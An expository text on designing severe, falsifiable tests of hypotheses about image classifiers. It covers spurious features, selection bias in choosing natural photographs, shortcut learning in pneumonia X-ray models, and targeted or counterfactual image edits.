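Morcos and Leavitt then improve one hypothesis in four stages. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons, which respond to a particular feature, "are the foundation of" a network's function. They call this very weak because "foundation" is so vague that no result could contradict it. The weak version is that if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This could be false, but finding such neurons would show little, because some might exist by chance or without mattering to the network.

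The average version replaces "important" with "necessary to maximize test accuracy" and predicts that removing selective neurons will lower accuracy. This is a causal claim that a definite result would refute. But removing almost any working part might do some damage, so the strong version predicts a pattern. For example, removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the loss should be larger for more selective neurons. The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents features mainly through combinations of neurons. If so, suppressing the combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

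They say that this final version also separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems overstated, because both experiments remove activity and so mainly test necessity. Elsewhere in the paper, they point out that removing single neurons can't show whether selectivity is sufficient. Removal is also a limited test of necessity, because the network was trained with the neuron in place and might not have needed it if trained without it. To address this, the researchers discouraged class selectivity during training in another study, and found that networks largely didn't need it.

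The boat hypothesis can be improved in the same way. "Water is central to how the classifier sees boats" is very weak, because "central" could mean almost anything. "If water matters, some pictures with high boat scores will show water" is testable but weak, because most pictures of boats show water, whether or not the classifier relies on it. "If the classifier relies on water, removing the water will lower the boat score" is about average. It specifies a cause and a direction, but not which pictures it covers or how large the drop should be. Clumsy editing could also lower the score by itself.

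A strong version fills these gaps. The one below assumes that scores run from 0 to 1.

| Part of the hypothesis | Statement for the boat classifier |
|---|---|
| Class | "Boat" |
| Feature | Visible water around the boat |
| Range of images | Daytime photographs of a single boat afloat, with the whole hull above the waterline in view |
| Predicted effect | Replacing the water with dry ground lowers the boat score by at least 0.2 more, on average, than a control edit of the same size elsewhere in the background |
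| Rival | The classifier relies on the hull, and any background edit of this size lowers the score by about the same amount |
| Result that would refute it | An average difference clearly below 0.2 |

The figure of 0.2 should depend on what the tester wants to know. If "boat" usually scores 0.2 higher than the next class, for example, a smaller drop would seldom change the prediction. A tester who chose the figure after seeing the results could make almost any hypothesis pass. With a figure of 0.001, even a negligible effect would pass, and the test would reveal little about how the classifier behaves in use.

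An average difference of 0.1 would refute this hypothesis, but by the definition of reliance, the classifier would still rely on water, only less than predicted. A single picture in which the score stays the same can't refute the hypothesis, because the prediction is about an average.

Passing would count against the rival hypothesis that the classifier relies on the hull, but not against every other rival. Replacing the water also removes its colour and ripples, so the tester would have to state the hypotheses that the classifier relies on one of these, and test them with other pictures, such as boats on a brown river.

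### How severe a test is

Two hypotheses that have both survived tests can still deserve different amounts of confidence, because one test may have been much easier to pass. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo developed the idea of severity to account for this difference. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition* (2026), she requires at minimum that data agreeing with a claim be treated as poor evidence for it if the method was practically incapable of finding flaws in the claim. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, quotes her stronger principle that a claim gains support when it passes a test that was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none. Mayo thinks that passing a severe test is positive evidence for a claim, although later evidence can still overturn it, whereas Popper would say only that the claim has not yet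 failed.

Watson expresses severity through two error rates. The tester uses the data $x$ to calculate a number $d(x)$, which measures how strongly the data disagree with a hypothesis $H$, and rejects $H$ if this number reaches a cut-off $c_\alpha$. The hypothesis passes a severe test if

$$d(x) < c_\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(d(X) \ge c_\alpha \mid H_1\big) \ge 1-\beta$$

where $H_1$ is the alternative and $X$ stands for data that the test might have produced. The first condition means that the data didn't disagree enough to reject the hypothesis. The second means that they probably would have if the alternative were true. The chance of rejecting a true $H$ is $\alpha$, and the chance of passing $H$ when the alternative is true is $\beta$. A severe test keeps both small.

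For example, take the claim that the boat classifier never outputs "boat" unless the image contains water. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that it responds only to hulls and misses one hull in ten. A tester gives it a picture of a boat on a trailer, with no water in view. If the claim is true, the classifier won't output "boat", so the claim is certain to pass and $\alpha$ is 0. If the rival is true, there is a 10% chance that the classifier misses the hull and the claim passes anyway, so $\beta$ is 0.1. With two such pictures, $\beta$ falls to 0.01 if the misses are independent, which they might not be if both pictures show the same boat from the same angle.

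These figures hold only against the rival hypothesis that the classifier relies on the hull. If it relied on an open horizon instead, and the trailer stood in a walled car park, the claim that it relies on water would pass every time despite being false, so the test would be useless against that rival. A report that a hypothesis "passed a severe test" should therefore name the alternatives the test could have detected.

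Watson argues that the most popular explanation methods don't provide even basic error rates. He discusses LIME, the method from the husky study, and SHAP, which also divides a prediction among its inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model that holds only near one input. If the classifier's behaviour there curves sharply, the same feature can get a positive, negative or zero weight depending on how large a neighbourhood the method uses, and the user usually gets no warning. When inputs are strongly correlated, it is also hard to tell which of them is responsible. Researchers have used an adversarial procedure to build a racist classifier that passed fairness checks with both LIME and SHAP.

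Watson also points out that testing a trained classifier should be much easier than testing most causal claims. A medical researcher can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time, but a tester with a fixed classifier can run the same input twice, with one part changed, and compare the results. The advantage is smaller for images, because the network's inputs are pixel values and "water" isn't one of them. Removing the water means changing thousands of pixels, which may change other things as well. But the tester can repeat the trial as often as they like, so there is less excuse for leaving a claim untested.

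Some methods do better, such as anchors, which Watson mentions and which the group that developed LIME proposed later. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the prediction stays the same, with at least a chosen probability, for inputs near the original one. A user can check whether it does. Watson adds that such methods often need a lot of extra computation and rest on convenient assumptions. Error rates for an explanation also cover only part of what people conclude from it. For example, a narrow margin of error on the weight of some pixels shows that the weight is stable, but not which property of those pixels matters.

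### Claims that networks see as people do

A dispute about human vision concerns evidence that a rival hypothesis could also explain. Many researchers think that neural networks are the best available models of how people recognise objects, and cite as evidence that networks predict human errors, judgements of similarity or brain activity. Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue that models should instead be judged on whether they explain experiments in which researchers change one variable to test a hypothesis. The reason, according to *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on networks, is that the good predictions may come from other factors that happen to go with the right answer.

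In one of these experiments, which Mayo describes, people and networks learn to classify objects from labelled examples, without being told that the arrangement of an object's parts determines its class. Both do well on new objects with a familiar arrangement. When the researchers rearrange the same parts, for instance by moving one from above another to below it, people typically put the object in a different class, but the networks give the same answer as before. The networks had apparently learned to classify objects by their parts, regardless of arrangement. Their earlier agreement with people was consistent with their using either the arrangement or only the parts, just as harbour scenes fit both the water hypothesis and the hull hypothesis.

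In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers and colleagues (2023) partly blame peer review, which they say favours studies that find similarities between networks and people. In a 2026 comment on Mayo's post, Bowers reported some progress, including a competition to build tests that make models fail, but also wrote that two leading conferences had rejected *MindSet* a total of three times. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because he is describing the reception of his own group's work. Still, a bias towards studies that find similarities would make the published similarities less informative.

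Other researchers accept many of the failures but draw different conclusions. Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, say that current networks' limitations on psychological tests often don't last, and that some newer networks favour shape over texture much as people do. Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, object to giving up models that can recognise objects for toy models that satisfy a checklist. Both points are reasonable as advice about which models to develop, but a claim about a particular network is still refuted if it fails a sound test. The refutation doesn't automatically apply to the network's successors. If the boat classifier's developers retrain it, for example, a tester has to repeat the test.

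Mayo suggests calling results like the one with rearranged parts "falsifying" rather than "negative". A negative result often means only that a test didn't detect an effect, perhaps because the test was too small or too noisy, whereas a falsifying result contradicts something the hypothesis predicted. If a tester removes the water from three harbour scenes and the boat scores vary too much to show a clear drop, the tester has learned very little. But if a larger test puts the average drop close to zero, with a margin of error well short of 0.2, the hypothesis has failed.

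### Exploration and usefulness

Some researchers would object that exploratory work can't meet these standards. Someone looking at a classifier for the first time doesn't know which features to name or how large their effects should be. Demanding a precise prediction at that stage could make them test the wrong thing carefully, or drop an odd observation that would have proved useful. Morcos and Leavitt largely agree. They describe intuition as essential for building understanding and say that an interpretability method doesn't have to test a hypothesis itself, as long as it suggests one that other methods can test.

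So the standard should apply to what people conclude rather than to how they explore. "The heatmaps suggest that the classifier may rely on water" doesn't need a severe test, but "the classifier relies on water" does. But the qualification tends to disappear as people repeat the claim, as it did when Dreyfus's "legend" became a plain statement of fact. If testers write down the hypothesis, its range and the result that would refute it before they open a fresh set of images, readers can see where exploration stopped and testing began, and the testers can't quietly adjust the prediction to fit the results.

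Engineers raise a different objection, that a hypothesis can be falsifiable and pass its test but still be useless. A researcher might correctly predict that a new way of grouping neurons will score well on some measure of tidiness, yet the result may not help anyone find or fix a fault. Researchers who choose their own measures can also pick ones that make their methods look good. On this view, explanations should be tested on a practical task, such as finding the planted features in the experiment by Casper and colleagues, where the right answers were known in advance.

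This is a good reason to choose hypotheses with the classifier's use in mind. A harbour authority that wants to count boats in a repair yard needs to know how often the classifier misses boats on land. It can't learn that from an average drop of 0.2 for edited harbour scenes, so the range should include photographs of repair yards and the prediction should concern missed boats. But practical success can't replace the comparison with a rival hypothesis. Suppose the developers retrain the classifier with many pictures of boats on land and it then misses fewer boats in the yard. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the old classifier had relied on water, because the new pictures would also have helped if it had relied on an open horizon. If the developers believed the water explanation anyway, they might trust the new classifier with boats in front of a harbour wall, where there is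 plenty of water but no horizon, without checking whether it could recognise them.

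## Finding natural photographs that could refute the hypothesis

The most direct way to test a hypothesis about a classifier is to run it on existing photographs. Nobody has edited them, so the result can't come from an editing flaw such as a badly retouched shoreline, and they are images that the classifier could be given in real use. However, photographs that could refute a hypothesis tend to be rare, which makes them hard to find.

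### From a hypothesis to a set of photographs

The tester first identifies which of the four combinations of boat and water could refute the hypothesis. Photographs of boats on land test the claim that the classifier needs water to recognize a boat, and photographs of lakes without boats test the claim that water alone is enough for it to report one. The tester also needs ordinary photographs of boats afloat from the same sources. If the classifier misses half of those too, then missing half of the boats on land is no evidence that it needs water.

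The tester can search a labelled collection for pictures labelled "boat" but not "sea", "lake" or "river", although labels are often incomplete. The 50 boats on land in the boat classifier's training set are unsuitable because the classifier may have memorised them. Unlabelled collections are much larger. The tester can search them using a network such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, to find pictures that match a phrase ("boat on a trailer") or resemble an example.

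*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automated this kind of search. It looked for web pictures in which a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, would report an object that wasn't there. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the vision-language model without containing the object, and the search returned 20 pictures for each description. A second version of the method searched with synthetic images instead of text. It found groups of pictures that few people would have thought to look for, such as pictures of beads in which one model reported leopards. For the object "dam", both versions found natural waterfalls and stretches of open water.

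The tester then has to confirm what each photograph shows. Augustin and colleagues used an object detector for this, which let them process an enormous collection but can make mistakes. For a few hundred photographs, two people can separately record whether each one shows a boat and whether it shows water, and the tester can drop any they disagree on. The tester runs the classifier only after this check, on every remaining photograph.

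### Choosing before scoring

The order of these steps matters. Suppose the boat classifier answers "boat" for 5% of photographs of lakes without boats. A tester who runs it on 2,000 such photographs and keeps only the ones it labels "boat" will have about 100 misclassified photographs. A reader who sees only those might well conclude that water is sufficient for the answer "boat", even though the classifier would misclassify only about five photographs in a random sample of 100.

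The same error can occur more subtly when people label the photographs. A photograph of a lake might show a speck on the horizon that could be a boat. If labelers hope to confirm the water hypothesis and know that the classifier's output was "boat", they may decide that the lake is empty. If the output was "not boat", they may decide that the speck is a boat and drop the photograph. Labelers therefore shouldn't know the classifier's scores.

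This precaution matters for claims about how often something happens. In 2025, for example, Yang, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark for vision-language models from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. This is a sensible way to collect hard cases, but GPT-4o's error rate on them wouldn't show how often it errs on ordinary questions. Claims that something always or never happens don't need the precaution, because one counterexample refutes them however the tester found it.

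Scored photographs can still suggest where to look. When a picture misleads the model, Augustin and colleagues retrieve 50 similar pictures, leaving out near-duplicates, and check whether the error recurs. But they keep only the pictures where it does, so the 950,000 they collected show that the errors are systematic but not how common they are.

### Spurious ImageNet

The test set Spurious ImageNet, from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, shows the whole route from a network's internal numbers to natural photographs. The last layer of the network multiplies each of 2,048 numbers by a weight for the class and adds up the products. The researchers kept the products separate and used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most among the training pictures of a class. This splits the score $f_k$ for class $k$ (before its conversion to a probability) into contributions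 from the components:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Here $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ adds to the score of picture $x$. If one component adds most to the scores of pictures of hummingbirds at a feeder, the feeder may be raising the score for "hummingbird". About 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds show such a feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

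To see what a component responded to, the researchers made a feature visualisation of it, starting from a plain grey picture. They used a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes, because an ordinary network produces only noise. For each class, they took the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten whose visualisations the network assigned to that class most confidently.

One researcher then looked at each synthetic picture, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, and heatmaps for all six. They marked the component as spurious if the synthetic picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training pictures all contained it, and the heatmaps mostly missed the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and produced 337 marked components. After a second person checked these, 322 remained,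 in 233 classes.

The researchers picked 100 of their 322 hypotheses, each for a different class, and looked for photographs that contained the feature without the object. They ranked the 9 million pictures in OpenImages by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, and two people went through the top of each list until they agreed on 75 pictures. The search also showed that a feature's name can be uncertain. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, and many of the pictures that ranked high for the "feeder" component showed red flowers, so the researchers also searched the photo site Flickr for feeders.

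They measured each network by its AUC, which here is the probability that the network scores a random test picture of the class higher for that class than a random picture with only the feature. A network that ignored the feature should reach 1, and one that couldn't tell the two kinds of picture apart would get 0.5. The table gives averages over the 100 classes for some of the networks. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes.

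| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 (source of the hypotheses) | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B AugReg | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B AugReg | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
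| ViT-L CLIP | Captioned web pictures (LAION-2B), then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

Training on ImageNet-21k probably helps because some of the features, such as flags and bird feeders, are classes in that dataset. But a model with a good average AUC can still do badly on some classes, and even a high AUC for a single class doesn't rule out wrong predictions. The ConvNeXt-L trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it predicted "quill" for more than 70% of the pictures that showed handwriting but no quill. The AUC was high only because pictures of real quills scored even higher. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69 and the model labelled all 75 pictures "puck". The puck in a hockey photograph is tiny or out of sight, so the researchers conclude that the network had learned to recognize the players and the rink but never the puck itself.

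These percentages don't show how often the networks make such mistakes in general, because the researchers chose the pictures after scoring them. They accepted a picture only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers predicted the class. For the robust network, the ranking also depends on the score, since $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is one of the score's terms.

This kind of selection may also favour networks that differ from the four. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* raises this concern about CLIP, because test sets built with ImageNet-trained networks contain ImageNet's shortcuts and may miss those CLIP learned from its own training data. But selection can't explain all the differences. ResNet101 wasn't one of the four, yet it did worse than ConvNeXt-B, which was one of them (0.748 against 0.802).

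A smaller check in the same paper avoids the problem. The researchers collected ten photographs each of bird feeders without hummingbirds, Venetian-style canals and buildings without gondolas, and American flags without flagpoles, without using predictions or $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ to filter them. The robust network labeled 6 of the feeder photographs "hummingbird", 8 of the Venetian-style photographs "gondola" and 7 of the flag photographs "flagpole". These results are better evidence than the 7,500 selected pictures that the features are often sufficient, but they cover only three of the 100 classes and one rather inaccurate network.

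Researchers have since used these classes to test newer models. In *From What to How* (2025), Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues tested several sizes of CLIP on 50 of the features and on others they had found themselves. CLIP was more robust to these features when it classified a picture by comparing it with the name of each class than when a simple classifier was trained on CLIP's internal description of the picture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) re-examined seven classes and found that graffiti still contributed to the answer "freight car" in a more recent type of network.

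*SpurLens* (2025) tests vision-language models on all 100 classes. GPT-4 proposed 32 features for each class, and the paper reports the feature with the largest gap in recognition between pictures with and without it. For the fish "tench", the gap was 22 percentage points for reeds with Llama 3.2, 8.7 for a dock with Qwen 3.5 and 5.3 for reeds with GPT-4o-mini. Reporting the largest of 32 gaps also means choosing the feature after seeing the scores. Suppose a model recognised 90% of tench whatever surrounded them. With 50 pictures in each group, the gap for any one feature would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the largest of 32 independent gaps would average about 12. A tester who wanted to know whether docks affect how well Qwen 3.5 recognises tench would have to measure the gap again on new pictures.

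### Photographs on which rival hypotheses disagree

When photographs are expensive to find and label, the best ones to collect are those for which rival hypotheses predict different answers. For example, the boat classifier might rely on water, an open horizon or the hull. If it relies on only one of these features, three kinds of photograph are enough to tell which.

| Photograph | Only water counts | Only an open horizon counts | Only the hull counts |
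|---|---|---|---|
| Boat afloat in front of a high harbour wall | boat | not boat | boat |
| Boat on a trailer in an open field | not boat | boat | boat |
| Empty canal between tall buildings | boat | not boat | not boat |

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, applied the idea to the tank legend by building the classifier it describes. They fine-tuned a CLIP network on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The network separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on new ones in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that fitted the same training labels in a different way, and they looked for the unlabelled pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. They report that the two most extreme pictures were enough to show the difference.

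The post gives no technical details or error counts, so it is better as an illustration of the algorithm than as evidence for it. The procedure also chooses pictures using the old classifier's answers, so a test of whether that classifier relies on brightness needs pictures chosen another way. A tester could calculate the average pixel value of each new picture, ask people which ones contain tanks, and then run the classifier on the darkest pictures with tanks and the brightest pictures of empty forests. If the classifier relies on brightness, it should get most of them wrong.

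*I Am Going MAD* (2020) used disagreement to compare two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. A program ran both on a huge unlabelled collection and selected the pictures on which their answers differed most, giving more weight to confusions between very different classes. Only those pictures then need human labels, and at least one classifier is wrong whenever the two answers differ. To test whether a classifier relies on water to recognise boats, a tester could similarly run a water detector and a boat detector over the collection and keep the pictures in which only one of them finds anything. This supplies rare combinations, such as a boat on land, without using the scores of the classifier under test.

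### X-rays from another hospital

In medicine, the test pictures often come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the study of the pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans.

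A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two places. (Here the AUC is the probability that a scan with pneumonia scores higher than one without.) Ranking patients by hospital alone would have reached 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.805 on scans from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on scans from the NIH alone, where the hospital can't help with ranking. On scans from Indiana it was 0.815.

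Networks trained at a single hospital did no better in Indiana, with AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, so this network's performance there was not unusually bad. The figure of 0.931 was misleading because much of it came from telling the hospitals apart.

The fall in Indiana couldn't establish the cause by itself, because the hospitals differ in many other ways. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines used for patients too ill to move. Mount Sinai's scans were also more likely to be labeled "pneumonia" when a radiologist had only mentioned the possibility. So Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both halves had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from the same hospitals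 and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on scans from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

The rise is convincing evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain, since only 39 scans there showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. The experiment also doesn't show which marks identified the hospital. A separate network recognised NIH scans almost perfectly, and on average 36 of a scan's 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Removing the metal token would therefore not have removed the shortcut.

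Later outside tests of pneumonia classifiers have had mixed results. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* found that the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by up to 0.19 on scans from a second hospital. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* reports 93% accuracy on an independent collection. A good result like this suggests that the classifier isn't relying on hospital marks, but it can't rule out a shortcut that exists in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A classifier that detected the tube might do well everywhere and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Testing for that would require scans taken before the tube went in.

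### Many differences at once

Photographs of boats on land differ from photographs of boats at sea in more than the water. The boat is often closer to the camera, its keel is visible, and there may be a tarpaulin over it. If the classifier fails to recognise the boat, any of these differences could be the reason. *Corner Cases* (Fatima et al., 2025) found that most of the networks tested relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre of the picture. A set of large, centred boats on trailers might therefore suggest that the classifier doesn't need water, even if it does need it to recognise small boats near the edge.

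Such differences can easily mislead, as they do with CounterAnimal, a test set for CLIP. It divides iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animal into an easy group with common backgrounds and a hard group with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) still uses it in this form. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) point out in *Concept Regions Matter* that the division also depends on CLIP's accuracy. One version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. When they hid parts of each picture to see which had produced the wrong answer, they attributed only 6.23% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% on the hard ones to the background, although the gap between the two error rates looks like an effect of the background.

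Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, and in some classes the animals held different poses in the two halves. But some correct answers depended on the background. CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it. These attributions come from a kind of heatmap, so they need testing too, but they are enough reason not to treat a fall in accuracy as a measure of reliance on the background.

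The tester can remove some of the differences by pairing each boat on land with a boat afloat of the same type, photographed at a similar size and angle. A tidal harbour comes closer to an experiment, because a fixed camera will photograph the same boats in front of the same quay with water at high tide and without it at low tide. Even then, some boats will lean over when they settle on the mud, and wet mud can look a lot like water.

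Matching also excludes many photographs, and there may be few to begin with. A tester who finds 40 photographs of boats on land but can match only 12 of them will learn little about a classifier that misses one boat in ten. Some combinations hardly exist, such as ice hockey without a rink. The tester has to edit photographs or make new images in those cases, and also when the differences that remain after matching matter too much.

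## Constructing images that could refute the hypothesis

A tester who can't find the right photographs can make them. To test whether the boat classifier relies on water, for example, the tester can replace the water in a harbour scene with dry ground and check whether the boat score falls as predicted. In a targeted edit like this, the tester decides beforehand what to change. If the score doesn't fall, the result contradicts the hypothesis.

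The tester could also run a counterfactual search on the harbour scene, using an algorithm to find the smallest change that makes the classifier output "car". This can suggest a hypothesis but can't test one, because the algorithm keeps searching until the prediction flips. Both procedures produce counterfactual images that can look identical, so anyone judging a claim based on such an image should find out whether the researchers named the feature before or after they saw it.

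### Pasting a feature into a picture

The activation atlas, a map of synthetic images, has led to several targeted image edits. Its developers ran a million ImageNet photographs through the InceptionV1 network and recorded the network's activity at one random position in each. A program then placed similar patterns of activity close together, averaged neighbouring ones, and made a feature visualisation of each average. The developers also estimated how much each averaged pattern adds to the score for each class, which let them see which patterns favour one of two similar classes over the other.

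When the developers compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one of the patterns favouring "scuba diver" looked round, shiny and metallic. The same pattern added strongly to the score for "steam locomotive", which suggested that adding a picture of a locomotive might make the network more likely to answer "scuba diver". The developers pasted one into a photograph labelled "snorkel", and the network's answer changed to "scuba diver". With a larger locomotive, the answer became "steam locomotive".

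They think the network was using its locomotive detector to recognise divers' air tanks. The pasted picture doesn't test that part of the explanation, because it contains no air tank. Testing it would require removing the tanks from photographs of divers and checking whether the score for "scuba diver" falls.

Comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" revealed a pattern that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the classifier's answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

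This is a fairly severe test, because few people who hadn't seen the atlas would expect adding a baseball to make the network label a whale as a shark. But the two animals look alike, and "great white shark" may already have been the network's second choice, so covering part of the whale with anything might have changed the answer. The developers therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise. Noise controls for covering part of the picture, but it doesn't look like an object. Pasting in an orange would test whether any round object has the same effect, and pasting in a baseball with its stitching painted out would test whether the stitching matters.

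Noodles seemed to favour "wok" over "frying pan", but pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for "frying pan" less than the other patches had lowered the scores for the original classes. The developers point out that the atlas showed only a small difference between the two classes for noodles. They suspect that the training set contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. If the atlas predicts the size of an effect as well as its direction, that is further evidence in its favour, but one weak patch isn't enough to establish this.

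The developers also tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the intended class in about two in five images. When the developers chose the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each image, the rate rose to about one in two. This higher rate can be compared with the control patch's rate only if the control gets the same choice of sizes and positions. If a noise patch flips 5% of images in any one corner, and the results in the four corners are independent, it will flip about 19% of images in at least one corner, even though the patch is no more effective.

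The patches were often enough to change the answer in one network, but these results don't show how common such weaknesses are, because the developers chose the patches from promising comparisons and found nothing similar for some other pairs of classes. In the atlas, the network also appeared to recognise a fireboat from windows, a crane and water. The windows pattern favoured "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network might use water to tell the two classes apart. A tester could check this guess by pasting water into photographs of streetcars.

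### Taking a feature out

In the study of the horse pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues both removed the source tag and added it to a picture of a sports car. Removing it weakened the Fisher vector classifier's answer but left the answer of the neural network they compared it with virtually unchanged.

The sports car stood on a green meadow, where horses often stand too. The Fisher vector classifier found no horse in the version without the tag, so the comparison also shows that grass alone wasn't enough. The tag may still work only together with grass. Adding the tag to an image of a car in a street would test this.

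The neural network is a partial control. Because its output hardly changed, the edit can't have made the horse generally unrecognisable. But the Fisher vector classifier might have reacted to any change in that corner, so it would have been useful to edit out a patch of grass of the same size. The heatmap is some evidence against this possibility, because after the edit it changed only where the tag had been.

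Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the reliance partly to how the Fisher vector classifier works. It computes separate descriptions of the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. A tag that usually appears at the bottom left therefore strongly affects the same few descriptions. If this explanation is right, moving the tag to the top right and changing nothing else should weaken its effect.

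The neural network also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded other pictures by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced plain blue strips, and an automatic grouping of the heatmaps suggested that the network was using them. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This edit is unusually clean because it changes no pixels in the original photograph.

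In the same study, heatmaps of the Fisher vector classifier showed that boats below the horizon often counted against the answer "boat", apparently because they hid some of the water. Painting water over one of these boats would test this explanation. The boat score should rise if the explanation is right, but fall if the classifier relies on hulls.

A tag is easy to remove because it is small and has a definite outline. Water around a boat is harder to remove because it takes up much of the picture, and whatever replaces it may also affect the boat score. The tester can try several replacements, such as grass, gravel and grey paint, and see whether the score falls with all of them. Even then, the edit can leave traces that affect the classifier.

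### Changing the scene in front of the camera

Sometimes the tester can change the real scene instead of editing the image. The 2019 skin cancer study mentioned earlier did this by comparing photographs of the same lesions with and without surgical ink. Because the ink is real, the pictures contain no pasted edges. However, the camera angle and lighting can differ between photographs, which wouldn't happen if someone added the ink on a computer.

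*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that had to distinguish harmless moles from melanomas. When there were markings next to the moles, the network mistook several for melanomas, and its specificity, the share of harmless moles it recognised as harmless, fell significantly. The study kept images with surgical markings in its own data because every lesion there needed removal and none was benign. This rules out mistaking a benign lesion for a melanoma, but the ink could still affect the results if doctors marked one type of melanoma more often than another. Adding or removing markings can therefore be an important test for one task and a less important one for another.

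In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus rotating on a turntable. They then measured how well CLIP matched each picture with ten descriptions of each animal. On average, the match with the correct animal was best when the toy stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Only the toy's orientation was being varied, so the result is good evidence that CLIP's output depended on it. However, the test covers only three toys, photographed against a plain background that pictures of real animals usually lack.

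A similar experiment for boats is to photograph a ship with a fixed camera before and after pumps drain a dry dock. Draining the dock also exposes the hull below the waterline, so the tester changes two things at once. If the boat score rises, the exposed hull may have raised it more than the missing water lowered it.

### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual search starts from a picture and a target class instead of a named feature. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, define the task as

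$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y' \ \text{ and }\ x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the altered one, and $d$ measures the distance between them. The classifier $f$ must give the altered picture the target class $y'$, and the picture must belong to $\mathcal{M}$, the set of realistic pictures. In practice, a program usually looks for a compromise, such as

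$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{M}} \; \log p(y' \mid x') - \lambda\, d(x,x')$$

where $p(y' \mid x')$ is the classifier's score for the target class, expressed as a probability, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the program penalises change.

The score term pushes the picture towards the target class. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 counts nearly three times as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, so the program will accept larger changes to make the class plausible than to make the classifier certain. Without this term, the best solution would be the original picture.

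The distance term keeps the result comparable with the original. A post by Machine Learning for Science gives the example of turning a horse into a zebra. A different photograph of a zebra would get a high zebra score, but it wouldn't show which changes to the horse would make the classifier predict "zebra". If $\lambda$ is too large, the prediction may not flip, and if it is too small, the program may change things that had no effect on the prediction.

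The realism condition matters because adversarial examples are often the easiest way to change a prediction. A closeness penalty makes them more likely, since invisible changes are small. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Looking in the Mirror* when they trained a generator with such a penalty. The generator learned to add invisible noise that changed the classifier's answer, which satisfied the score and distance terms but left no visible change for a person to examine.

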